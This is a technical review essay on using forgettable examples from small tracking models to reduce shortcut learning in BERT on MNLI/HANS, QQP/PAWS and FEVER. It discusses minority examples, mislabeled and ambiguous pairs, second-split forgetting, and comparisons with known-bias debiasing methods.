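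Better evidence comes from an experiment that removed the exceptions. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used eight drawings of bugs, six that follow a one-feature rule and two exceptions that break it. They trained small networks on the same 240-trial sequences that 207 people saw. When the bugs appeared in random order, the networks' average accuracy on the exceptions stayed below chance until trial 139. Accuracy on the exceptions took a median of 144 trials to pass 60%, compared with 48 for the bugs that follow the rule.

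Another group saw many exceptions early and none in the last block of 48 trials. Networks trained in this order were 12.9 percentage points worse on the exceptions than those trained in random order. After one more block with the usual mix, the difference was gone. This fits the idea that updates on majority examples undo what a network has learned about exceptions, and that a few new exceptions restore it. Even in random order, about 20% of the people who were applying the rule with its exceptions in one block were no longer doing so in the next.

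In ordinary training, the exceptions are never absent for that long, but they are spread out. With the batches of 32 that Tu and colleagues used, one of MNLI's 727 fully overlapping non-entailments appears about every 17 updates, and any particular one about every 12,000 updates.

Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, describe how a model can repeatedly forget examples it has learned. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 and picked out the images whose loss changed most from one step to the next. Many of these images fell into paired groups that share a conspicuous feature but have different labels, such as planes against a blue sky and other objects against a blue sky. A step that strengthens the link between sky and "plane" lowers the loss on the planes and raises it on the other images, and the next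 step can reverse this. The losses of the two groups therefore swing in opposite directions, sometimes by growing amounts.

A forgetting count should detect something close to this, but Rosenfeld and Risteski tracked losses, and a loss can swing widely without the prediction becoming wrong. That may be why Toneva and colleagues found a plane against a clear sky among their unforgettable images. The swings also affect both groups, so this mechanism could make a network forget majority examples too.

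For text, the clearest loss is of knowledge the model had before fine-tuning. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) gave entailment pairs to RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, as a fill-in-the-blank exercise. Fine-tuning on 512 examples per label raised its accuracy on MNLI from 51.1% to 84.3% but lowered its HANS score from 62.6% to 54.8%. On the non-entailments that reuse the premise's words in a different order, median accuracy fell below 10%. Forgetting counts track only training examples, so they would not have recorded these drops on test pairs.

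## What ends up in the forgettable set: minority examples, wrong labels or merely hard cases?

If a tracking model learns minority examples late or forgets them after learning them, they should make up a larger share of its forgettable set than of the training data. But a model can also fail on an example because the label is wrong or the example is hard for reasons unrelated to any spurious correlation.

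### The size of the set

In *Robust Natural Language Inference Models with Example Forgetting*, Yaghoobzadeh, Tachet and colleagues (2019) give the size of each MNLI forgettable set before and after they balanced the labels. They trained on the balanced sets.

| Tracking model | Accuracy on held-out pairs | All forgettable pairs | After balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 64.0% | 100,345 (26%) | 63,390 (16%) |
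| Bi-LSTM | 69.6% | 76,270 (19%) | 46,740 (12%) |
| BERT | 84.5% | 32,387 (8%) | 17,748 (4.5%) |

A balanced set has the same number of forgettable pairs for each label, 21,130 in the case of the bag-of-words model. If that was the most balancing allowed, one label had only 21,130 forgettable pairs and the other two averaged about 39,600. Training on the full set would therefore have changed how common each label is. But balancing discarded 37% of the pairs, presumably including many minority examples.

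### Word overlap and negation

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues checked the forgettable sets in two ways, first by comparing the average word overlap of each label. In MNLI as a whole, entailments have more overlap than other pairs, and in QQP, paraphrases have more than non-paraphrases. The sets from the bag-of-words model and the bi-LSTM reverse this order for both datasets. In FEVER, the gap between the labels only narrows, which may be because FEVER's best-known shortcut is the wording of the claim, not its overlap with the evidence.

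They also counted negation words, which are a cue for contradiction. About 31.5% of all contradictions in MNLI contain one, compared with 9.9% of those in the bag-of-words set. Since the three labels are about equally common, roughly 5% of the contradictions with a negation word ended up in that set, compared with 21% of those without one.

Both results are good evidence that the sets contain a smaller share of majority examples than the training data. The negation result is weaker evidence about minority examples, because a contradiction without a negation word only lacks the cue and doesn't go against the pattern. The minority examples for this pattern are entailments and neutral pairs that contain a negation word, and a count of contradictions leaves them out.

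The reversed averages are more direct evidence, but a set with reversed averages can still contain many majority examples. Suppose every pair has an overlap of either 80% or 20%. In the training data, 70% of entailments have high overlap and 70% of non-entailments have low overlap, so the average overlaps are 62% and 38%. In the forgettable set, only 45% of entailments have high overlap and only 45% of non-entailments have low overlap. The averages are reversed, at 47% and 53%, but 45% of the set still fits the majority pattern.

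We should also expect some reversal from any tracking model that relies on overlap, since its mistakes will tend to be the pairs where overlap is misleading. The result therefore confirms that the small models use this shortcut, but it doesn't show how many of their mistakes the shortcut causes.

### How many of the pairs are minority examples?

A random sample of 63,390 MNLI pairs would contain about 117 of the 727 fully overlapping non-entailments that Tu and colleagues counted. If the balanced bag-of-words set contained all 727, it would have six times as many as the random sample, but they would still make up only 1.1% of the set.

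Three years after the first preprint, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) published an actual count in *Looking at the Overlooked*. They trained their own bag-of-words tracking model and got a forgettable set of about 66,000 pairs, of which 782 (1.2%) were non-entailments with complete word overlap. Tu and colleagues found only 727 such pairs in all of MNLI, so the two groups must have matched words differently. We therefore can't divide one count by the other to find what share of the minority examples the set caught.

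The share is higher under a looser definition. The set had 6,350 non-entailments with an overlap of at least 80%, including the 782. Rajaee and colleagues also counted minority examples at the other end of the scale, where low overlap is a cue for non-entailment. The set had 1,801 entailments with an overlap of 20% or less, of which 482 had no words in common. Altogether, 8,151 pairs, or 12% of the set, go against the overlap pattern. In their plot of the overlap distribution, the set covers these pairs better than MNLI as a whole does.

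I would treat 12% as a generous figure for overlap, because a stronger model gets many of these pairs right. When Rajaee and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on SNLI, it correctly classified only 13.3% of non-entailments with complete overlap, but 83.0% of those with at least 80% but incomplete overlap. Entailments with some overlap but less than 20% were harder than this second group, at 55.5%.

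Overlap is only one pattern, so some of the remaining 88% may be minority examples with respect to negation, sentence length or something nobody has noticed. But many are probably just too hard for a model that ignores word order. The bag-of-words model gets 36% of held-out pairs wrong and BERT gets 15.5% wrong. Even if all of BERT's errors are among the smaller model's, BERT gets at least 57% of the smaller model's mistakes right. Those pairs could still be minority examples, since BERT learns some of these too. But they show that a pair can be in the set because the tracking model is limited, and pose no particular problem for the main model.

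### What memorization hides

Every final error belongs to the forgettable set, so if a bag-of-words model did as badly on training pairs as on new ones, its set would contain at least 36% of MNLI. The full set contains 26%, and balancing reduces it to 16%. The gap of ten percentage points between 36% and 26%, or about 41,000 pairs, consists of pairs that we would expect the model to get wrong but that it learned during training and got right at every later check.

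The same calculation gives about 43,000 missing pairs for the bi-LSTM and 28,000 for BERT. The missing pairs make up 29% of the expected mistakes for the bag-of-words model, 36% for the bi-LSTM and 47% for BERT. A stronger tracking model thus makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of its expected mistakes is missing because it fits the training data. This is one reason to track a small model for a short time.

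We don't know how many of the missing pairs are minority examples, but memorization probably affects minority examples more than most. An exception that the model memorizes in its second epoch and then retains has the record 01111, the same as an easy example. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* attributes the high training accuracy on minority examples to such memorization. It identifies "critical" neurons that strongly affect a network's training performance on minority examples but barely affect its performance on the majority.

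Minority examples may still be detectable after a network has memorized them. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, studied networks that had finished training, when loss no longer separates the minority from the majority. Applying a fixed disturbance to the inputs changed predictions far more often for minority examples than for majority ones. The explanation is that the network fits the majority with one shared rule but memorizes each exception separately, which makes those predictions easier to disrupt. Rebalancing the training data with the detected examples raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using true group labels. However, a network also has to memorize mislabeled examples one at a time, so the same test would presumably flag those too.

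### Wrong labels

Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, and the mislabeled images rose to the top of their forgetting ranking. None of the mislabeled images was unforgettable. The same images were forgotten much less under their original labels, so the images themselves were not unusually hard.

Mislabeled examples and minority examples look alike to a model because both combine a feature that points to one label with a different recorded label. For example, if every hypothesis word in an entailment occurs in the premise and an annotator mistakenly marks the pair "neutral", the dataset now contains a non-entailment with complete overlap, just like a real minority example.

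Majority examples are so much more common that even a low error rate among them can produce many false exceptions. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 MNLI pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. If annotators had mislabeled 5% of the supporting pairs as non-entailments, they would have created about 108 false exceptions, roughly two fifths of 261. I don't know the real error rate for these pairs, but Rajaee and colleagues mention that SNLI, which crowd workers wrote in a similar way, has noisy examples "especially in minority groups".

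In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) measured label error rates in two related datasets, PAWS and the fact verification dataset VitaminC. Four language models relabeled 160 examples from each, and two experts then reviewed every case where the models' combined answer differed from the original label, without seeing either label. They found errors in 6.2% of the PAWS examples and 8.1% of the VitaminC examples, or about 10 and 13 cases. The samples are small, so the confidence intervals extend down to 3.0% and 4.4%. The method also misses any wrong label that the language models agreed with.

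These rates may not apply to MNLI or QQP, although Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues describe QQP's labels as noisy. Even low rates would matter, because each percentage point of wrong labels in MNLI is about 3,900 pairs, more than five times the 727 fully overlapping non-entailments. The table shows how much of each full forgettable set the mislabeled pairs would make up if the tracking model failed on all of them.

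| Wrong labels in MNLI | Share of bag-of-words set | Share of BERT set |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 12% |
| 3% | 12% | 36% |
| 5% | 20% | 61% |

These are upper limits, because a model can memorize some wrong labels within five epochs. They suggest a trade-off in choosing the tracking model. A weak model's set contains many pairs that are merely hard for it, while a strong model's set is smaller but could consist largely of labeling errors. That would help explain why BERT reached only 49.6% on MNLI when trained only on its own forgettable pairs, compared with 74.7% when trained on a random set of the same size. But a set full of correctly labeled exceptions could also have this effect, by teaching BERT the reverse of the usual patterns.

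### Pairs without a single right answer

Careful people also disagree about some entailment pairs. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) separate annotation errors, where someone chose a label for an invalid reason, from human label variation, where people have valid reasons for different labels. Annotators relabeled 500 MNLI pairs and explained every label, producing 1,933 explanations. In a second round, they judged whether each label and its explanation made sense, producing 7,732 judgments. GPT-4 was the best automatic method for finding the errors, but it did worse than people.

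*Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) describes a similar exercise with 122 MNLI pairs. In one pair, the premise says that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos in arguing for air strikes, and the hypothesis says that this position has won him a large following among pundits. The new annotations were split 40% entailment, 30% neutral and 30% contradiction. Since 110 of the 122 pairs were chosen because the original annotators had disagreed, they can't be used to estimate how common such cases are.

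The other 12 pairs are more informative because all five original annotators had agreed on them. According to *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), the original label was still the most popular for all 12, but some of the new annotators chose other labels and gave legitimate reasons. So an MNLI pair can be open to real disagreement even when its original labels were unanimous.

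Each training pair has one recorded label, and when a pair is ambiguous, a model often can't predict which label was recorded. I therefore expect the forgettable set to contain many ambiguous pairs. These can't be corrected the way wrong labels can, and extra training on them may teach the main model little more than the preferences of individual annotators.

### Second-split forgetting

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, tried to separate different kinds of hard examples by looking at what a network forgets when it moves on to new data. Their procedure is as follows:

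1. Divide the training data at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Train a network on A until it gets every example right.
3. Continue training the same network on B alone.
4. After each epoch on B, check which examples in A the network still gets right.

The first-split learning time of an example in A is the earliest epoch of step 2 after which the network always gets it right. The second-split forgetting time is the earliest epoch of step 3 after which the network never gets it right again. Unlike with ordinary forgetting counts, the network stops training on the example after step 2, so its prediction for that example in step 3 depends on what it learns from B.

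Maini and colleagues found that when a network trained on one set of examples, A, is then trained on a second set, B, it forgets mislabeled examples from A quickly, rare ones slowly and complex ones not at all. If A contains a photograph of a cat labeled "dog", the many correctly labeled cats in B pull the prediction back to "cat". A rare example has few or no similar examples in B, so its prediction only drifts, in no particular direction. A complex example belongs to a large group that is hard to learn, but B has enough correctly labeled members of that group to keep the prediction right. They proved a version of this for a linear model with more weights than examples. At some point in the training on B, the model has very probably forgotten the mislabeled example but not the rare one. With unlimited training, the prediction for the rare example ends up close to chance.

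Their experiments on images mostly agree. In a mixture of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, the network learned many of the photographs as slowly as the mislabeled images, but forgetting time clearly separated the two groups. To study rare examples, they built a dataset with 20 classes, each containing five kinds of object, with between 32 and about 500 images of each kind. Learning time depended strongly on how many images there were of the same kind, but forgetting time hardly depended on it.

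They also tried BERT on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. The ten sentences they list as forgotten soonest all have wrong labels, such as "Lacks depth" marked positive. This is encouraging for text, but a list of ten examples doesn't give an error rate.

Maini and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in several image datasets to measure how well each score finds wrong labels. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random mislabeled example as more suspicious than a random correctly labeled one. An uninformative score has an AUC of 0.5.

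| Dataset | Forgetting count | Number of epochs correct | Confidence over training | Second-split forgetting time | Learning and forgetting times combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.580 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.300 | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
| Imagenette (photographs) | 0.781 | 0.912 | 0.786 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| MNIST | 0.377 | 0.998 | 0.965 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
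| EMNIST (handwriting) | 0.386 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.997 |

For CIFAR-10, they summarize the result as 0.94 for second-split forgetting and 0.58 to 0.90 for measures from the first half of training. But that range leaves out the network's confidence in the recorded label over the course of training, which scored 0.947. On three of the five datasets, counting the epochs in which the network was right also did slightly better than the second-split forgetting time. This count is the number of 1s in a record such as 01011, and it needs no second round of training.

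The forgetting count is surprisingly bad at finding mislabeled examples, given that Toneva and colleagues found mislabeled images at the top of their ranking. Maini and colleagues suggest that the network often learns mislabeled examples so late that it has little time left to forget them. Toneva and colleagues rank never-learned examples as the most forgotten, whereas Maini and colleagues trained until the network had learned everything. This difference matters less for the text experiments, because their forgettable sets include never-learned pairs.

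### Why this doesn't isolate minority examples

A score can have a high AUC for detecting wrong labels without separating them from minority examples, because most of the correctly labeled images in the comparison are ordinary. Minority examples also differ from the "rare" examples in the theory, which the proof assumes have nothing in common with the large groups. A minority example shares a feature with a large group that has a different label. Training on B should therefore pull the model's prediction for it toward the wrong label, much as it corrects the prediction for a mislabeled example.

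When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from airplanes in CIFAR-10, the first images it forgot included airplanes against green backgrounds and horses against blue ones. The labels were right, but the network had been relying on the background. Maini and colleagues present this as a way to discover spurious correlations, and it looks useful for that. But deleting the earliest-forgotten images as labeling errors would have removed these minority examples.

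The method can also mistake wrong labels for rare examples. When Maini and colleagues put wrong labels in rare groups of their artificial data, the network forgot them about as slowly as it forgot correctly labeled rare examples, because the second training split, B, contained too few similar examples to correct them.

Adding this step to the text method would take much more computing time. On four GPUs, Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained either small model for one epoch on MNLI in four to six minutes, so tracking for five epochs takes at most half an hour. Maini and colleagues allow up to 100 epochs for each half. Scoring all the data would require running the procedure twice, with A and B swapped, for up to 200 passes over the full dataset, or 13 to 20 hours. The bag-of-words model has only 560,000 parameters and might never get all of its half right. BERT could, but it would also need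 around 20 hours, at about 30 minutes per epoch and 20 epochs for each half.

The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change, also matters. If it is too low in the second round, the network forgets almost nothing, and if it is too high, the network may forget everything. But the score is fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between forgetting times from different seeds, compared with 0.52 for learning times. The score still worked with the Adam optimizer, which made the learning time nearly useless for finding wrong labels.

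### Recent work on noise and minority examples together

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, measured how much wrong labels harm methods that look for minority examples. They randomly changed some of the training labels in Waterbirds and recorded worst-group accuracy.

| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
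|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group distributionally robust optimization | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| AFR (gives more weight to high-loss examples) | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| KNN-RAD (corrects labels using similar examples) | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER (their own method) | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

AFR loses almost 30 percentage points when a tenth of the labels are wrong. A rough count from Waterbirds, which has about 3,500 landbirds on land and 56 waterbirds on land, shows why. Changing 10% of the labels mislabels about 350 of those landbirds as waterbirds, while about 50 of the real waterbirds on land keep their label, so false minority examples outnumber real ones by about seven to one. Nobody seems to have run this test on forgettable sets, but forgettable sets should have the same weakness because they also collect examples that a model gets wrong.

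POTER uses the minority images in a small validation set, which has correct labels and group labels, as a reference instead of relying on the model's mistakes. It weights each training image by how well it matches the reference images with the same label. The comparison uses optimal transport, a method for turning one collection of points into another with the least total movement. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" gets a low weight because it doesn't look like the reference waterbirds. Before any noise was added, the two minority groups had average weights of 6.3 and 10.2, where equal weighting would give every image a weight of 1.

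Wrong labels do even more harm when they are concentrated in the minority groups. As Jo and colleagues raised the error rate in those groups from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. At 60%, most waterbirds on land are labeled "landbird", which matches the background, so the data has lost most of the examples whose label and background disagree. POTER still reached 78.3% at that error rate.

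But POTER needs group labels for its validation set, so someone must already have named the bias. Language models might offer a way to remove wrong labels without naming it. When the models used by Nahum and colleagues were more than 95% confident in a different label, the original label was wrong over two thirds of the time. Removing or correcting the flagged training labels improved fine-tuned models by up to 4%. Today's much stronger models could probably find the wrong labels in a forgettable set more accurately. But if the checker had the same bias as the tracking model, it would remove minority examples along with the errors.

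## How are forgettable examples used in training, and how much did it help on entailment, paraphrase and fact verification?

A forgettable set mixes minority examples with mislabeled ones and ones that are just hard, so a model trained mostly on it could easily get worse. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues therefore train the main model on all the data first, then briefly on the forgettable set. Their 2019 preprint covered only entailment, and the 2021 paper added paraphrase and fact verification.

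### The procedure

1. Train a small tracking model on the whole training set for five epochs. After each epoch, record whether it gets each example right.
2. Collect the forgettable set: every example that the tracking model forgot at least once or never learned.
3. Discard examples with the more common labels until all labels are equally frequent in the set.
4. Fine-tune the main model on the whole training set for three epochs.
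5. Fine-tune the same model for three more epochs on the forgettable set alone, at a lower learning rate.

The third step comes from the preprint, which describes it for MNLI. The researchers presumably balanced the QQP and FEVER sets too, because the size of each one they list is a multiple of the number of labels.

| | MNLI | QQP | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 392,703 | 384,348 | 242,911 |
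| Forgettable set, bag-of-words model | 63,390 (16%) | 71,116 (19%) | 76,368 (31%) |
| Forgettable set, bi-LSTM | 46,740 (12%) | 76,634 (20%) | 68,406 (28%) |
| Learning rate, first round | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.00002 |
| Learning rate, second round | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.000005 |

The first round of training on all the data is necessary because training on forgettable examples alone fails. He, Zha and Wang (2019) report much the same failure in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. They trained a bag-of-words model on MNLI, removed every pair it classified correctly and fine-tuned BERT on the rest. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 54.9%.

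The second round of training is much smaller than the first. On MNLI, it has 16% as many updates, at a fifth of the learning rate. Multiplying the number of updates by the learning rate gives a rough idea of how far training can move the weights, and by this measure the second round is about 3% of the first on MNLI, 4% on QQP and 8% on FEVER. These figures assume that the learning rate follows the same schedule in both rounds.

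The method also differs from simply giving forgettable examples more weight. On MNLI, the main model trains on each forgettable pair six times and on every other pair three times. The last three passes use a fifth of the learning rate, so a forgettable pair's total weight is only about 1.2 times that of any other pair. Such a small difference would probably have little effect in a single round of training. The order probably matters more, because the forgettable examples come last and no easy majority examples follow that could move the model's parameters back. Training once on all the data, with a weight of 1.2 on the forgettable pairs, would test this.

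### The two tracking models

Both tracking models turn each sentence into a list of numbers, a vector, without looking at the other sentence. They start from GloVe, a published collection of word vectors with 300 numbers per word. If *p* is the vector for the premise and *h* the vector for the hypothesis, the model joins four vectors end to end:

[*p*, *h*, |*p* − *h*|, *p* ⊙ *h*]

At each position, the third contains the absolute difference between *p* and *h*, and the fourth contains their product. A two-layer network then predicts the label from the result.

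The bag-of-words model makes *p* and *h* by pooling each sentence's word vectors, so "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor" get the same vector. The difference |*p* − *h*| is then zero, as it would be if the hypothesis repeated the premise word for word. The model would have to memorize something about the particular words in this pair to label it correctly as non-entailment, so such pairs are likely to end up in the forgettable set.

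The paper's main text describes the pooling as the mean of the word vectors, but the appendix describes it as their maximum in each dimension. Both methods ignore word order, but they produce different vectors and so may produce somewhat different sets of forgettable examples. Anyone repeating the experiment exactly would need to check the released code.

The bi-LSTM has two bidirectional layers with a hidden size of 200, and takes the maximum at each position of the top layer's output. It can represent word order within a sentence, but it must compress each sentence into one vector before comparing the two. BERT processes both sentences together and can compare them word by word.

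The bag-of-words model has 560,000 parameters, the bi-LSTM has 2 million, and BERT-base has about 110 million. The first two counts must exclude the word vectors, since 560,000 parameters would cover fewer than 1,900 words.

### The cost

On four Tesla P100 GPUs, one epoch of BERT takes about 30 minutes on MNLI, 20 on QQP and 30 on FEVER. For MNLI, tracking takes 20 to 30 minutes, the first round takes 90 and the second takes about 15. The whole method therefore takes a little over two hours, compared with an hour and a half for ordinary fine-tuning. Tracking needs to be run only once for each dataset, however many main models use the result.

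Some methods that need a known bias take longer. Confidence regularization fine-tunes BERT twice, because it also needs a teacher model. He et al. found that BERT learned slowly under their method, so they trained it for eight epochs instead of four.

### Results with BERT

The table gives accuracy in percent for the base version of BERT, averaged over several seeds. The number after ± is the spread between seeds, presumably the standard deviation.

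| Test set | Ordinary fine-tuning | Second round, bag-of-words set | Second round, bi-LSTM set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4 ± 0.1 | 83.1 ± 0.3 | 82.9 ± 0.4 |
| HANS | 62.9 ± 1.5 | 70.5 ± 0.7 | 70.4 ± 0.9 |
| QQP | 90.9 ± 0.4 | 89.0 ± 0.9 | 88.0 ± 0.8 |
| PAWS-QQP | 34.5 ± 1.5 | 48.8 ± 5.2 | 47.6 ± 4.1 |
| FEVER | 86.1 ± 0.3 | 87.1 ± 0.2 | 86.5 ± 0.4 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, first version | 57.7 ± 1.3 | 61.0 ± 1.4 | 61.7 ± 1.2 |
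| FEVER-Symmetric, later version | 64.7 ± 1.1 | 67.0 ± 1.5 | 66.6 ± 1.0 |

Performance improved on all the challenge sets, and the choice between the two tracking models made little difference. Larger pretrained models also improved on these sets.

On entailment, accuracy on HANS rose by 7.6 points on average. With five seeds, the standard error of that difference is about 0.7 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The paper also mentions an improvement of 8.4 points, but this is a less fair figure because it compares the best of the five seeds (71.3%) with the average of the ordinary models.

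MNLI accuracy dropped by 1.3 points, or about 130 of the 9,815 test pairs. The losses were on entailments, especially those with high word overlap. The gains also did not extend to three other entailment test sets.

The gain on the paraphrase dataset PAWS-QQP is the largest, at 14.3 points, but also the least stable. With a spread of 5.2, one run could easily score 44% and another 54%. The average score is still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

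The whole gain could also come from BERT answering "not a paraphrase" more often. A classifier that gave this answer for a random 47% of the pairs would also score 48.8%. In Utama and colleagues' experiments, ordinary BERT gave it for only about 8% of the pairs.

Class balance cannot explain such a shift. Paraphrases make up about 37% of QQP pairs but half of a balanced forgettable set, which alone should make BERT answer "paraphrase" more often and lower its score on PAWS-QQP. Something else about the forgettable pairs must have outweighed this effect.

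QQP accuracy fell by 1.9 points. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues suggest that wrong labels in QQP could explain some of the loss. Some correct answers may be counted as errors because the test labels are wrong, and BERT may learn wrong training labels from the forgettable set.

**Fact verification.** The gains on FEVER-Symmetric are much smaller, at 3.3 points on the first version (about 24 more correct answers out of 717) and 2.3 points on the later one (about 16 out of 712). The gains are larger than variation between seeds would explain, but the test sets are small, and the pairs in the first version come in related groups of three, so they are not independent tests. A new set written in the same way could give a noticeably different gain.

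FEVER is also the only task where in-distribution accuracy rose. The one-point increase could come partly from training for longer, because the researchers report a control for training length only for entailment.

### Is it the choice of examples?

The control on entailment replaced the forgettable set with 63,390 random MNLI pairs, the same number as in the bag-of-words set. After a second round of training on these pairs, BERT scored 84.3% on MNLI and 63.6% on HANS. The random pairs produced only 0.7 points of the 7.6-point gain, well within the spread of ordinary BERT. Extra training at a low learning rate does almost nothing by itself, so the gain must come from the choice of pairs. The control doesn't show which of the forgettable pairs are responsible, or whether the minority examples matter more than the rest.

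Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also compared several tracking models on entailment:

| Source of the second-round pairs | Number of pairs | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words model | 63,390 | 83.1 ± 0.3 | 70.5 ± 0.7 |
| Bi-LSTM | 46,740 | 82.9 ± 0.4 | 70.4 ± 0.9 |
| BERT | 17,748 | 83.0 ± 0.4 | 68.9 ± 1.4 |
| Overlap model | about 200,000 | 83.9 ± 0.4 | 69.5 ± 0.9 |
| Random choice | 63,390 | 84.3 | 63.6 |

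BERT's own forgettable set raised its HANS score by 6.0 points, less than the small models' sets did. To check whether this was because BERT's set is much smaller, the researchers used a random sample of 17,748 pairs from the bag-of-words set for the second round. The result was still significantly better than with BERT's own set. Pairs that a weak model fails on therefore seem more useful than pairs that BERT fails on, which is consistent with the concern that a strong model's forgettable set contains a larger share of wrong labels.

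The overlap model is the bias model that uses overlap features other researchers had designed by hand for HANS. Its forgettable set contains about half of MNLI. Training BERT further on this set gave a slightly worse HANS score than using the bag-of-words set, but lowered the MNLI score by only 0.5 points. The larger set probably includes many ordinary pairs that help BERT retain what it learned in the first round. Knowing the bias in advance gave no advantage on HANS here, but it may have reduced the loss on MNLI.

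### Comparison with known-bias methods on entailment

The main competing methods all use *b*, the probability a bias model assigns to the correct label. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) compared reweighting examples by 1 − *b* with several more complicated methods.

During training, a product of experts multiplies the main model's probabilities by the bias model's and rescales the results to sum to 1. At test time, it uses the main model alone. Suppose there are two labels and the main model gives each a probability of 50%. If the bias model gives the correct label 90%, the combined probability is 90% and the error is 0.1. If the bias model gives the correct label only 10%, as it might for a minority example, the error is 0.9, so the training signal to the main model is nine times as large. He et al. call their method residual fitting, but it uses the same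 formula.

In the learned-mixin method, the main model sets how much weight the bias model gets on each example. Clark and colleagues found that the main model sometimes sets this weight to zero and learns the bias anyway. They added a penalty to discourage this, but chose its size using the test set.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues compare final scores, and theirs is the highest average on HANS. However, each group trained its own ordinary BERT as a baseline, and the baseline scores differ a great deal, so the next table also gives each group's gain over its own baseline.

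| Method | Input to the bias or tracking model | Change on MNLI | HANS before | HANS after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgettable set (Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues) | words of both sentences | −1.3 | 62.9 | 70.5 | 7.6 |
| Reweighting (Clark and colleagues) | overlap features | −0.7 | 62.4 | 69.2 | 6.8 |
| Product of experts (Clark and colleagues) | overlap features | −1.3 | 62.4 | 67.9 | 5.5 |
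| Learned-mixin (Clark and colleagues) | overlap features | about 0 | 62.4 | 64.0 | 1.6 |
| Confidence regularization (Utama and colleagues) | overlap features | 0.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 | 8.0 |
| Product of experts (Utama and colleagues) | overlap features | −1.6 | 61.1 | 69.2 | 8.1 |
| Residual fitting (He and colleagues) | hypothesis only | −0.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 15.4 |
| Residual fitting (He and colleagues) | words of both sentences | −2.4 | 51.6 | 65.4 | 13.8 |
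| Residual fitting (He and colleagues) | overlap and negation features | −2.8 | 51.6 | 68.7 | 17.1 |

He and colleagues don't give accuracy on HANS, so the figures in the last three rows are conversions. They report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for each label and each of the three kinds of HANS pair. If *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the scores for the two labels, the error rate *e* follows from

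1/*e* = 1 + ½ [*F*₁/(1 − *F*₁) + *F*₂/(1 − *F*₂)].

Averaging over the three kinds of pair gives 67.0% for the version with the hypothesis-only bias model. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues report 67.1%, presumably from a similar calculation.

Forgetting no longer ranks first when methods are compared by their gains on HANS. Residual fitting gained about twice as much, but it started from a BERT that was close to chance, which left more room for improvement. The lower start may be due to a different learning rate. The residual fitting experiments by He and colleagues used 0.00002 on MNLI, while the two groups whose BERT started at 61.1% and 62.9% used 0.00005. Since ordinary training settings can change the HANS score by ten points, small differences between methods from different papers mean little.

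The best methods' final scores also differ little compared with the variation between seeds. The spread on HANS is 0.7 for forgetting, 1.2 for confidence regularization and 2.6 for the product of experts that Utama and colleagues trained. Clark and colleagues give no spread but mention high variance between runs. Forgetting's 1.4-point lead over confidence regularization is about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence of a real difference.

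The difference on MNLI is clearer. Confidence regularization scored 84.3% (spread 0.1) and forgetting scored 83.1% (spread 0.3). Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also average the MNLI and HANS scores, and the two methods then nearly tie, at 76.7% and 76.8%. This average weights both scores equally, so someone whose data looks like MNLI would still have good reason to prefer confidence regularization.

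*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* reports another variant, debiased focal loss, which multiplies each example's loss by (1 − *b*)². A minority example with *b* = 0.1 gets 81 times the weight of a majority example with *b* = 0.9, compared with nine times under simple reweighting. Debiased focal loss raised HANS accuracy from 61.9% to 69.3%, while a product of experts reached 66.3%. The paper's highest figure is 72.0%, but that came from tuning on HANS itself.

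The forgetting method did about as well on HANS as the best methods that target word overlap, although its tracking model had no overlap features. Its performance on MNLI dropped somewhat more than that of most of those methods.

### Comparison on paraphrase

On PAWS-QQP, the 2021 paper compares forgetting with only one competing method, confidence regularization, which reached 39.8%. Forgetting scored nine points higher, with almost the same accuracy on QQP (89.0% and 89.1%). This is its clearest lead on any of the three tasks.

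Confidence regularization has a particular problem with QQP, however. Utama and colleagues found that overlap features alone correctly classify almost 80% of the training pairs. The bias model gives the correct label a probability above 0.8 for 53% of all pairs, compared with 12% for MNLI. Most QQP training targets therefore give the two labels nearly equal probability, which leaves the main model little to learn from.

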